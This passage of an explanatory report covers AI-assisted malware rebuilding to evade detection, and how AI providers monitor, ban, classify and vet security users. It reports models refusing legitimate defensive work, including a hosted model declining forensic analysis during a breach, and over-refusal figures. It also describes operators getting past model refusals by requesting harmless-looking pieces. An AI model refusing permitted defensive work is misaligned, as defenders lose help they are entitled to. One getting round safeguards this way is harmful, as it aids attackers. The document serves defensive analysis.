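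Two other companies examined the malware itself. Microsoft saw the group "rapidly iterating" on its main Windows spying program. Comments in a second program discussed Microsoft's detections, and their style made Microsoft suspect that a model had helped write the program. ReversingLabs, which analyses files for security teams, received five builds of one of the group's programs in 25 days. Each had a different hash, a fingerprint that changes when any byte of a file changes, so a list of known hashes would have missed every new build. The builds contained only two variants of the code, so most rebuilds probably changed little.

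ReversingLabs cautions that its data can't show whether AI produced the builds. A person could have made the five builds in 25 days. ReversingLabs had identified the malware weeks before Anthropic published its findings, so the rebuilding did not hide the group from everyone.

A second group in Anthropic's report, whose operators spoke Chinese, automated a related kind of testing. Its agents looked for flaws in security and network products, wrote code to exploit them, tested the code on copies of the products in a lab, and revised it until it worked. One of these workflows found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. The group was attacking the defenders' software directly rather than trying to get malware judged benign, but it also tested in private, where the vendors could not see the tests.

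### Has AI shifted the cost to defenders?

Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders. A new detection used to slow attackers down because a person had to rebuild the tool. Now, "at least in theory", capable attackers can get past detections faster than defenders can develop and deploy them.

Anthropic saw the loop in use but published nothing on how long the rebuilt versions lasted. Elsewhere in its report, the company makes the narrower claim that AI threatens defenders' ability to impose costs through static detections alone.

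A simple model gives an idea of how faster rebuilding could help the attacker. Suppose each release goes undetected for *d* hours, and the attacker then takes *a* hours to release a rebuilt version. The malware is undetected for *d*/(*a* + *d*) of the time. The hours below are illustrative, since nobody has published real ones for this group.

| Hours until detection (d) | Hours to rebuild (a) | Share of time undetected |
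|---|---|---|
| 48 | 72 | 40% |
| 48 | 2 | 96% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% |

Cutting the rebuilding time from three days to two hours raises the share of time the malware is undetected from 40% to 96%. If defenders then detect each version in two hours instead of 48, the malware is still undetected half the time. They would have to detect each version within 80 minutes to bring the share back to 40%.

The three-day starting point may be too slow for criminals with money. Some crypting sellers already promised a new disguise within 24 to 48 hours, which gives a share of 50% to 67% in this model. For these buyers, AI mostly makes fast rebuilding cheaper.

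The model's biggest assumption is that every rebuilt version works and avoids detection as well as the last. Defenders learn from each version they catch, so later versions may not last as long. If each one lasted half as long as the one before, the sixth would be detected after 90 minutes. By then, just over four days after the first release, the attacker would be undetected for 43% of the cycle, little better than with slow rebuilding.

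The model also leaves out failed rebuilds. If each attempt took two hours and one in ten worked, a new version would take 20 hours on average and the share would be 71%. The success rate would have to fall below 3% before the agents were as slow as the three-day rebuild. So the agents could fail most of the time and still help the attacker a lot, as long as failed attempts stay private and defenders get no samples from them.

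Detection also doesn't happen everywhere at once, contrary to the model. Another product may catch a version that the attacker's test product misses. But Anthropic found that some of the group's malware was designed to stop victims' computers from receiving security updates, so a signature written later would never reach those machines. Defenders can look for computers whose updates have stopped.

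A spy who hopes to stay in a network for months gains a lot from quick rebuilding, but a thief may not need it. In another of Anthropic's cases, criminals went from first access to bulk data theft in hours, so detection after 48 hours would have been too late even if they had never rebuilt anything.

### What has turned up on ordinary computers

Unit 42 found that only 12 of 405 AI-linked malware samples had reached computers protected by Palo Alto Networks. This seems to be evidence that automated rebuilding is either rare or doesn't work well, because otherwise malware made with AI should be reaching many victims.

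The researchers gathered the samples from the company's sandbox service, VirusTotal and published research. They included almost anything connected with AI, even cryptocurrency miners that merely had "ChatGPT" in the filename. They then searched customers' records for the 405 files and found 12, all of which had raised alerts. The 12 came from only five families of malware, and seven were builds of FunkSec, ransomware that researchers believe a model partly wrote.

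FunkSec's developer compiled those seven builds over six days in January 2025. Unit 42 considers that pace a sign of AI help, but Palo Alto's products caught all seven. Nobody knows whether the developer had tested the builds against those products, so this case shows only that rebuilding quickly isn't enough to evade detection.

The 3% share (12 of 405 samples) is not a success rate for attackers, because many of the other samples were ones nobody had tried to put on a victim's computer.

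The count was also published in August 2026, but its records from customers' computers run only from December 2024 to June 2025. The earliest activity in Anthropic's report dates from December 2025, so Unit 42 could not have seen GTG-20006's rebuilt malware, or much of what attackers have done with models released since June 2025.

A more basic problem is that the researchers could search only for files that somebody had already found and connected with AI. This leaves out malware that nobody had caught and malware that a model had rewritten without leaving a recognisable trace. The study is good evidence that little of the known AI-linked malware was reaching Palo Alto's customers in early 2025, but it can't establish how much unknown AI-linked malware there was.

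Arctic Wolf, another security company, studied a later and much larger collection. Between February 2025 and February 2026 it found 22,331 files in malware repositories that matched its rules for spotting AI-written code, such as comments in the style of a tutorial. About 8,700 of the files (39%) were not flagged by any signature-based antivirus product when they were collected.

That figure may exaggerate the danger. Some of the files could not run because they relied on software components the model had made up, so an antivirus product that ignored them had not missed a threat. Arctic Wolf could link only 1.4% of the files to known groups and didn't measure how many had reached victims. When it ran a selection in its laboratory, its own endpoint product blocked most before they started and detected suspicious behaviour in others.

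The two studies are compatible. New files often get past signatures, but products that combine several methods still catch most of those that researchers have found. However, both companies sell such products, and neither tested malware that an attacker had repeatedly adapted to the products.

### The 832 banned accounts

Records of attackers' requests to AI models avoid one of these problems, because they can include malware that no antivirus company has found. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques.

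The 67.3% figure for writing malware comes from this study. Of the accounts, 84.4% had used AI for at least one method of avoiding defences, and about 65% had used it to disguise files or code.

The study can't show how many attackers had automated the testing loop, because MITRE's catalogue has no entry for an AI agent that carries out several stages of an attack by itself. Guru and colleagues call for extending the catalogue. An attacker who asked once for help disguising a file and one who ran agents continuously would both count towards the 65%. Four-fifths of the accounts used Claude Code, a tool in which the model can write and run programs, so most at least had the means to automate the work.

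The percentages describe only some of the accounts that Anthropic caught. Guru and colleagues chose these 832 accounts because their records were detailed enough to classify, and attackers who ask a model for many things leave more detail than those who ask for one. The records contain requests and the model's answers, so they can't show whether the malware worked or got past a detector.

The researchers rated 33.5% of accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56.1% in the second. They accept that better detection of misuse may explain some of the rise, and their score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. The rise also isn't evidence of more malware testing, because attackers' use of AI to develop malware and other tools fell by 12% over the same period. Uses that imply the attacker is already inside a network, such as listing its user accounts, became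 more common.

### What Google and OpenAI have seen

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes an earlier stage, when a person still ran the process. OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts that appeared to belong to Russian-speaking criminal groups. Over several conversations, the operator worked on the same malware code, including features for avoiding detection. The model refused openly malicious requests, so the operator asked for harmless-looking pieces and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI found no evidence that its models gave the group abilities unavailable from public sources, but it could not check what happened outside its platform.

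This limit affects any provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages. If one model writes the malware and another revises it after a detection, each provider sees requests that could be ordinary programming. If the attacker runs an open-weight model themselves, no provider sees the requests.

Google can compare more kinds of evidence because it draws on investigations of break-ins as well as on the use of its Gemini models. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports that several groups were trying out AI to disguise malware. Some malware used a model to rewrite its own code while running. Russia-linked attackers targeted Ukrainian organisations with other malware that contained harmless filler code written by a model. Google called this work "often experimental", which fits the trial-and-error samples in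 Arctic Wolf's collection better than it fits GTG-20006.

When attackers use another company's model, Google has to infer from their code that they used AI. It was highly confident that criminals had used AI to find and exploit one previously unknown flaw, though it didn't believe they had used Gemini. One clue was a severity score in the code's notes that the model had made up. This method works best on careless attackers, because more careful ones would remove such clues.

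By November 2026, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) described attackers as shifting to autonomous attacks. Autonomous attacks include much more than malware testing, since an agent can break into a network with stolen passwords without having to get past antivirus software.

Providers also decide which cases to publish. Anthropic presents its cases as the most notable and novel that it has found, not as typical misuse. Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the company gave no figures for the overall scale of the misuse it detects. It is therefore unclear how many groups other than GTG-20006 have such a loop.

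Publishing even selected cases hurts the provider by putting its name in headlines about spying. David Agranovich, who works on security at Google, pointed out to critics that the public knows about this group only because Anthropic investigated it. He warned that companies will stop sharing such findings if they have no incentive or obligation to do so.

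## What can AI providers see and stop?

Scan4You's operators promised to hide customers' malware from antivirus makers, and Trend Micro could watch the service only because of a mistake. An attacker who uses a hosted model has no such protection, because the model runs on the provider's computers. The provider receives every request, including any code in it, and its model generates every answer.

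Attackers expose even more to the AI provider when they automate the testing loop. If a person scans the malware and then asks a model to change it, the provider sees the code but may not learn the reason for the change. If an AI agent runs the loop, the model has to read each verdict to choose the next step, so the verdicts pass through the provider's systems too. GTG-20006 automated its rebuilding this way, which gave the provider a fuller view than Trend Micro ever had of Scan4You's customers.

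A provider may also see an attack earlier than anyone else. Anthropic says an AI company may see people building a propaganda campaign, while a social media site usually sees it once the posts are circulating. Likewise, an antivirus company normally first sees malware after its release.

### Why several requests reveal more than one

Most requests for help rewriting malware look like ordinary programming. OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as modifying code or translating text, that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. If an antivirus product wrongly flags a harmless program, its developer may ask a model the same question as a malware author. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns of behaviour rather than relying on single exchanges.

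Suppose one user in 10,000 is testing malware, and such users are ten times as likely as others to make a certain kind of request. One such request raises the probability that a user is testing malware to only about 0.1%, which is far too low to justify a ban. But if the user does four different things, each ten times as common among malware testers, the odds rise 10,000-fold and the probability reaches 50%. A fifth raises it to 91%. This assumes that the signals are independent, which they often aren't. For example, a professional hired to attack a client's network might produce all five.

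In 2025, a Russian-speaking operator kept reworking the same malware code, which OpenAI took as a sign of continuing development rather than occasional testing. In another case from around the same time, Korean-language accounts each stuck to one kind of task, but many were active during the same short periods. A provider that examined each account separately would have seen only fragments of the operation.

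Some of the evidence comes from outside the conversations. OpenAI linked a group of Chinese-language accounts to known hacking groups partly because someone had reportedly used one account's registration email address to send phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening malware.

A provider can misjudge an account's risk by counting the attack techniques it uses. Guru and colleagues gave their maximum risk score to the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025. That group used 30 of the techniques in MITRE's catalogue, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, and some low-risk accounts used more. It stood out because it had connected the techniques so that an AI agent could carry them out in sequence. Providers therefore have to look at how requests are connected as well as what each one contains.

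### What providers do about misuse

Providers' usage rules give them grounds to close an account. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, the company's rules may forbid illegal activity, damage to systems and attempts to get round safeguards. Automated tools search for signs of violations, and trained staff assess the flagged accounts in context. The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*, a summary of the same statement, adds that OpenAI may ban a user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones.

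The rules do little without technical safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several layers of safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests. It also runs separate systems, called classifiers, to detect signs of misuse, and some of these monitor the model's internal activity. Staff investigate past activity and shut down attackers' accounts. For accounts OpenAI considers higher risk, the model refuses a broader range of requests and the monitoring covers more context, including earlier conversations.

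Anthropic's most capable models have classifiers that can block a request for ransomware or bulk data theft as it arrives, according to Guru and colleagues. Google says it protects Gemini with classifiers, safeguards inside the model and account closures, and uses what it learns from misuse to strengthen its classifiers and models.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on prompts designed to extract forbidden help with hacking. The model refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These prompts are harder than ordinary traffic, and the 91.5% figure counts only the model's own refusals, not other safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries. But the provider sees every failed attempt, unlike the maker of an antivirus product that an attacker tests offline, and several failures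 in a row are a strong sign of misuse.

Investigators can't examine every suspicious account at once, so they need to rank them. Guru and colleagues add up separate scores for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. Multiplying the scores would give zero to an account that had produced working malware but had no known victim, as is the case for anyone testing malware before release. Testers may still not rank high, because methods of avoiding detection were about equally common among the highest-risk and lowest-risk accounts, and the highest scores went to attackers operating inside victims' networks.

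After banning an attacker, providers share identifying details called indicators, such as the attacker's internet addresses, domains and file hashes. Anthropic shares them with governments and other companies, and publishes some. File hashes go out of date soonest because they change with every build. Domains and account details usually take more effort to replace.

Sharing findings can also reveal that an attacker uses more than one provider. In 2025, Anthropic's published account of an influence campaign let OpenAI recognise the operators as people it had banned the year before. OpenAI's ban had not ended the operation.

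If AI providers routinely passed suspected malware to antivirus makers, the antivirus makers could write detections before its release, and a hosted model would be as unattractive for testing as VirusTotal. The AI providers report sharing indicators case by case, which is far less than routinely sharing suspected malware.

### How quickly and how often do the measures work?

OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, or about two a month. Many ran scams or propaganda campaigns rather than making malware. Anthropic's 832 accounts average 16 a week and are only some of those it banned. Neither number is enough to calculate a success rate, because nobody knows how many malicious users the companies missed.

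Attackers can sometimes keep using an AI tool for weeks. The Hacker News' *Russian-Speaking Hacker Uses Google Gemini CLI to Control Botnet* (2026) describes 200 session logs from a lone criminal who used Google's command-line AI tool between 19 March and 21 April 2026. Among other things, the criminal used it to crack passwords, control hacked computers and plan a fraud against elderly people.

In other cases, the first warning came from outside the provider. Anthropic began investigating a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers who track the Wagner mercenary group. Its existing systems had apparently not flagged the operation. Anthropic confirmed the finding, removed the account and built automated detection for similar behaviour.

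Outside tips could help a provider estimate the share of malicious accounts it misses. Suppose outsiders report 50 malicious accounts, and the provider's own systems had already flagged 30 of them. If the 50 were a fair sample, the provider would be catching about 60% of malicious accounts. The real share would probably be lower, since careful attackers are harder for both outsiders and the provider to find. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published individual cases, but not this kind of comparison.

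The sooner a provider bans an attacker running a testing loop, the fewer working versions the attacker gets. At the earlier example's rate of one working version every 20 hours, an agent running day and night would produce about one if banned on the first day and about 25 if banned after three weeks. Blocking a request immediately is better still, but the provider has the least evidence when it has only a single request to judge.

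### Stolen keys

A program connects to a hosted model with an API key, a secret code the provider uses to identify which customer to charge. Criminals steal these keys from companies' software, websites and computers. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In another, a lone French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political groups and media entirely on stolen keys, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets.

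Neither attacker was known to be running a testing loop, but a stolen key would work for that too. The key's owner, a legitimate customer, would be billed for the attacker's requests, which would appear under the owner's name. Repeated requests would then be weaker evidence of a testing loop, because the attacker's would be mixed with the owner's. If the owner is a software company, thousands of requests to modify code may be normal.

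If an attacker is using a stolen key, closing the account would punish the victim, so the provider has to cancel the key and get the owner to replace it. The owner may notice the theft first, through an unexpected bill or requests that no employee made. Anthropic advises organisations to protect AI keys as carefully as the passwords to their main systems.

Attackers can also steal AI access through a victim's cloud account. SecurityBrief describes a case from Google in which an intruder switched on AI services in a victim's account and sought more graphics hardware to run AI work there. Google says it disrupted several such campaigns by disabling accounts and other assets. A request for extra hardware is a useful clue because a cloud company can spot it without reading anyone's code.

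### Malware that consults several models

An attacker who uses several providers can keep operating after any one of them bans the attacker. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program meant to steal passwords and cryptocurrency, which Talos found with its CAIRN toolkit and announced in September 2026. The program can ask up to four hosted models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google's Gemini) what to do next and take the action with the most votes, instead of waiting for a criminal's orders.

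CLOSEDQUORUM doesn't rebuild itself to avoid detection, so it isn't a testing loop. Talos has not confirmed that anyone has used it against a victim. The public version contained placeholder keys, and Talos never saw the whole system run. But CLOSEDQUORUM's developer had links to criminal forum posts about payment card fraud, so the tool is unlikely to be just a research project.

Malware that uses several AI services limits what any one provider can do. According to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026), the program can keep working if one of the services is unavailable. All four companies, which are based in China, France and the United States, would have to act to stop all of its decisions.

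But because all the active models answer the same question, each provider sees the whole series of decisions, and one that recognised the pattern could warn the others. A provider sees much less if the attacker divides the work between models. The program also has to carry working API keys, as its development versions did. A defender who finds a key in a sample can report it to the provider, which can cancel it and look for the account behind it.

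Malware of this kind was still rare in 2026. Fetterman told reporters that he had found roughly nine named families, including research projects, in about a year of public reports, and that CAIRN then found about 20 more examples. In July 2025, an early example called LAMEHUG got its commands from a Qwen model through the hosting company Hugging Face. Qwen's weights are open, but the requests went through Hugging Face, which could have cut off access.

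### Models that no provider watches

If an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, the developer has no account to close and can't add safeguards to copies already downloaded. Google acknowledges it has no direct way to stop attackers from building their own AI tools, and says it instead monitors the criminal market for such tools.

Late in 2026, the best open-weight models were some months behind the best hosted ones. How much that gap matters depends on what the attacker needs, and for rewriting malware it probably matters little. LLMalMorph used an open-weight model, and GTG-20006 managed without Anthropic's strongest models. Once an open-weight model is good enough for a task, further progress in hosted models doesn't take that ability away.

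The gap between hosted and open-weight models matters more for harder work. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. If hosted models reach that level first and their providers control access, defenders have some time to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar help from an open-weight model. If it takes four months to find a flaw, fix it and install the fix, a three-month gap would leave the flaw open for a month. Many organisations take much longer than four months just to install updates.

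Attackers still seem to value hosted models. In one of Anthropic's cases, a Russian-speaking criminal stole AI companies' keys and attacked about 30 such companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to reach it failed. According to Google, some criminal services advertised as independent AI models also depended on commercial ones. Hosted models may be more convenient, since a good open-weight model needs expensive hardware and someone who can set it up. If so, monitoring hosted models will continue to catch many attackers, though probably fewer of the best organised.

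Defenders have some ways to find malware that uses an open-weight model. Fetterman's CAIRN can search for signs that a program runs a model on the victim's own computer. But if the attacker uses the model only to rewrite the code beforehand, the finished program doesn't need to contain any of those signs.

### The privacy cost of monitoring code

Companies give hosted models unpublished products, passwords left in files by mistake, and details of flaws they haven't fixed. A provider that searches this material for signs of malware testing can see all of it. Anthropic's investigation of one Chinese-speaking group shows how much a provider can learn about its users. Anthropic identified two operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, and knew that one of them had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job at another.

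Most people would accept this for spies, but investigators also look at people who turn out to be innocent. In the earlier example, where one user in 10,000 is testing malware, a reviewer who acted on a single suspicious request would examine about 1,000 accounts for each malicious user found. Waiting for four signals would cut this to two.

Looking at patterns protects innocent users from unnecessary investigation, but it also reduces their privacy. To connect four signals, the provider has to keep each user's history for longer and link conversations the user may think of as separate. A provider that deleted everything after a day would know less about its users, but it would either miss slow-moving attackers or act on weaker evidence.

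Providers can reasonably reply that software does most of the reading. OpenAI says that human reviewers have limited access to user information, work in secure systems and are bound by confidentiality. Customers of endpoint security products already accept something similar when those products send suspicious files to the vendor. But a hosted model receives everything the user gives it, not just selected files.

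Confidentiality rules also don't settle when a provider should pass information to the police or a government. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", which leaves the decision largely to the company. The case for sharing is strong when there is an identifiable victim to warn, but weaker when the evidence is a series of coding requests that a security researcher might also have made.

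Mistakes can also interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow, pause or stop harmless tasks, including some with no direct connection to security. Cisco Talos cites a breach at Hugging Face in July 2026, during which the company's main hosted model refused to analyse forensic data. Users who lose work this way, or who don't want a provider to read their code, can switch to open-weight models. If many of them do, the provider loses legitimate customers, and attackers who also switch become harder to see. Providers therefore have a security reason, as well as a privacy one, to keep monitoring narrow and to tell users what triggers a human review.

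## How can providers help defenders without helping attackers?

A defender who finds an unfamiliar script on an office computer may paste it into a language model and ask whether it is malicious. An attacker can ask the same question about their own script, revise it if the model flags it, and ask again. Defenders inspect code every day, and the wording of a request rarely shows whether it comes from a defender or from an attacker testing malware.

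A provider could refuse these requests or answer them for everyone. It could also give fuller answers to users whose identity and work it has checked, or answer everyone but keep the code and share it with antivirus makers. OpenAI and Anthropic now block some security requests by default and relax the blocks for users they have vetted.

### What refusals cost

A provider that refuses to inspect code does little to hinder attackers, who can test their malware by buying an antivirus product, paying for a private scan or running an open-weight model. Defenders have the same alternatives, but they may need an answer within minutes and may be allowed to use only the AI service their employer has approved.

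Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models, though it gave no overall figure. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that its safeguards for screening security requests can block legitimate defensive work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* help page warned in October that classifiers on its generally available models might interrupt malware analysis, although they allow users to review their own code and sort security alerts.

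OpenAI also tested how often its models would carry out advanced offensive requests, such as chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for vetted security teams, completed 57.3%. Security researchers had complained about the requests it left undone, and its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95.0%. The test covered offensive work, so it doesn't measure how often a model refuses someone who only wants a script inspected. A provider could measure that by collecting ordinary requests from malware analysts and counting the refusals.

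Even a low rate of mistaken refusals matters when an AI agent does the analysis, because one investigation involves many requests. If an agent makes 40 requests per investigation, and each has an independent 2% chance of being wrongly refused, the chance of at least one mistaken refusal is 55%. An agent that stopped at the first refusal would leave more than half of its investigations unfinished.

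Refusals can also come when defenders most need help, as Hugging Face found during its breach in July 2026. Malware authors can exploit them too, since a comment like GuardBreaker's can only work on a model that refuses certain subjects.

### Answering everyone

The argument for answering everyone is that an attacker gains little from one more verdict. Antivirus products already give unlimited verdicts, and an open-weight model will give reasons as well. This argument is weaker when defenders use the same hosted model as their LLM analyst, because the attacker then gets something close to the defender's own verdict.

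A provider could reduce this risk by having its model inspect code for anyone but refuse to disguise it. Attackers and defenders both need to ask whether a file is malicious, but defenders have less need for help making a flagged file harder to detect. The model would also refuse some honest users, such as a developer whose harmless program an antivirus product has wrongly flagged, but that developer can report the error to the antivirus maker.

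This division would stop a provider's model from doing both steps of the loop, the ability that made GTG-20006's agents so convenient. An attacker could still take the hosted model's verdict and have an open-weight model make the changes.

### Who gets verified access

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* that OpenAI was expanding it in April from a limited group to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In August, OpenAI split the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had one level of access until October 2026, when the company introduced three.

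| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, code review |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised attacks to test the organisation's own security, research on software flaws |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking reported flaws |
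| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks, development of offensive tools |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |

Malware analysis falls in the lower tier of both programmes, where the checks are lighter. OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key, a small device that proves the account's owner is present. Organisations must verify their business details, and OpenAI then does its own eligibility checks, according to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and organisations for their legal name, address and registration number. Both companies also require applicants to describe their security work.

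The higher tiers require more evidence. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation has to show that it registered at least a year ago and employs two certified testers. It also has to supply a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access.

Google has been more selective. On 2 September 2026 it launched its Fairwind Program for what its *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* calls a trusted group of cloud customers, government agencies and security partners. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* also lists healthcare providers and telecommunications companies among the defenders it prioritises. The programme focuses on finding and fixing software flaws, so it is less directly relevant to malware inspection. A month later Google released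 its Gemini 4 Argon model to Fairwind members before anyone else, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. Google published no selection criteria for an earlier security model, according to TechRepublic's July 2026 article *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview*, so it is hard for outsiders to judge who is missing out.

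### What approval changes

Approved users get fewer refusals, but they still get some. OpenAI and Anthropic apply their general usage rules at every tier, and Anthropic forbids activities such as extortion and mass data destruction for all users. OpenAI leaves the relaxed safeguards off by default. An administrator has to enable them for an organisation, and in OpenAI's coding app the user also has to turn them on before making a request.

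OpenAI says its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards under Daybreak Blue and relax them only under Daybreak Red, which individuals can't apply for. An independent malware researcher who wants fewer refusals therefore has to use an older OpenAI model. Anthropic, by contrast, includes Claude Mythos, one of its strongest models, in its lowest tier.

Withholding the newest models makes sense if they are the most dangerous in the wrong hands, but inspecting a script takes far less ability than finding an unknown flaw in an operating system. A provider that could relax safeguards for malware analysis alone would not have to withhold its best model for analyzing code from security analysts.

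OpenAI has also changed how it describes permitted work. *Trusted Access for Cyber*, a help page from the time of GPT-5.5, listed "detection evasion & bypass investigation" among the things that approved users might do, but later pages don't. OpenAI's terms for participating companies ban help with evasion but exempt authorised security testing, so the work probably remains allowed in some cases. Defenders may well need to do it. A company that alters known malware in a laboratory to see whether its own detector still works is running the testing loop, and its requests would look much like an attacker's. Approval at least gives the provider a reason to believe that the company owns the detector it is trying to beat.

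### How verification fails

An identity check confirms who someone is, but only partly indicates what they will do. Nitrogen, the ransomware group that posed as real companies to buy security licences, could try the same with an AI provider. An impostor that asks only for malware analysis faces the lighter checks, and that access is all it would need to test malware. The checks still have some value, because a criminal who has shown a passport and their face has more to lose than one who paid Scan4You in Bitcoin.

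Attackers can also steal an approved account. To limit the damage, Anthropic requires organisations in the programme to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 even its lowest tier will no longer accept long-lived keys. The criminals linked to ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks. A key that expired after seven days would have limited them to a week at most, unless they also stole the replacement.

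The checks shut out some honest people. Before the October changes, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* stated that the company expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake. Anthropic also considers factors that an applicant can't change, such as its country's legal environment and whether a government could force it to hand over access. Organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers get a more cautious review.

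Approved users can also lose access. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users described losing Daybreak Blue and being unable to verify again. A reply attributed the problem to a technical fault that had affected a limited number of people.

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days. That is fast for a review, but some criminals go from first access to bulk data theft in hours, so defenders have to apply before they need the help. The smallest organisations are the least likely to do so, because they have no security staff to think of it.

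Those organisations may still benefit through the products they buy. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* lists security companies that build its models into their services, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a similar plan. Customers of these products don't have to pass a provider's identity check, because the security company runs the model for them.

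### How much should a verdict explain?

Anthropic argues that a user who receives only a specific output, such as a patch or a security alert, poses much less risk than one who can prompt the model directly. This is a good argument about users who might steer a model into writing an attack, but it doesn't work as well for the testing loop, because the alert is the information the attacker wants. An inspection service has to decide how much to put in the alert even if users can't prompt the model behind it.

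A service that returns only a verdict slows an attacker down, because the verdict doesn't show what to change. If one of 20 details in a file triggered the alarm, an attacker who changed them one at a time would need about ten attempts on average, compared with one if the service named the detail. But the attacker would eventually succeed. Attacks using only verdicts have worked against PDF detectors and against the spam filters Lowd and Meek studied. The extra attempts are a real obstacle only where someone can count them, as a hosted service can when one account submits hundreds of slightly different versions of a file.

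Verdicts without explanations also make the service much less useful to honest analysts, especially when the detector makes many mistakes. In the example with one malicious file in a thousand, only 28% of the alarms from Trident's rules and second opinion were real. An analyst with 100 such alarms and no explanations would know that about 72 were false, but not which ones.

Delaying verdicts hurts the attacker in a different way, by making each rebuild take longer. In the earlier example, malware that went undetected for 48 hours and took two hours to rebuild was undetected 96% of the time. Suppose the attacker needs three verdicts, one after another, for each rebuild, and the service delays each one by a day. Rebuilding then takes 74 hours, and the malware is undetected 39% of the time, about the same as when a person did the work by hand.

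Those figures apply only if the attacker has no faster detector to test against, which is often not the case, and submits one version at a time. The service would have to limit submissions per account, or an attacker could send many variants on the same day. Results delayed by a day would also be useless to a defender in the middle of an intrusion, but they would suit routine work, such as checking software that a company plans to install next month.

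It makes sense to give full reports to verified users, who need reasons and are easier to trace if they misuse the reports. According to OpenAI, Sophos already uses OpenAI's models in a product that checks whether attackers could exploit weaknesses in a customer's systems and cites the evidence behind each verdict. That evidence goes to the system's owner, who should have it, but a person who submits malware for analysis may be its author.

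A service could tell unverified users what a program does without giving the evidence behind its verdict. "This program copies saved browser passwords and sends them to a server" helps an office worker decide what to do next, and the program's author already knows what it does. Pointing to the line or string that led to the verdict is more useful to the author, and also to a professional analyst who wants to check the model's work. A description of behaviour may still reveal that the detector noticed something the author thought was hidden, but it would give unverified users a better answer than a one-word verdict.

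A provider that limits explanations in its inspection service has to apply the same limits to its general models, or anyone could paste the file into the ordinary chat model and get the explanation there. As a result, its classifiers will sometimes interrupt honest users who ask what a piece of code does. The limits are easier to justify for finished programs than for source code, since programmers constantly ask models to explain source code.

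### Should providers share what people submit?

VirusTotal instead shows everyone detailed results, including the verdicts of dozens of antivirus engines and Code Insight's written reports. To offset the help this gives attackers, it shares the uploaded files with defenders, which people agree to when they upload a file.

Criminals paid Scan4You for scans they could have had for free, which is the clearest evidence that the rule deters testing. Some malware developers still test on public scanners, but defenders then get an early copy of the malware, so the rule is useful even when it doesn't deter testing. The rule doesn't affect groups such as Black Basta that test on their own machines.

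Applying the rule to AI providers would expose confidential code. People choose which files to upload to VirusTotal and want them checked, but someone using a coding assistant may give it an entire unreleased product, including passwords, without thinking of this as submitting anything. Almost no business would accept having everything shared, and providers would lose those customers before they caught many attackers.

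A provider might share only the files that its own detector flagged. If the detector had the full Trident system's false-positive rate, a provider that shared every flagged file would give outsiders about 300 of every million harmless files scanned, including some of its customers' private work. The rate could be higher for programmers' code, since much of it is new and some of it, such as backup software, does things that malware also does.

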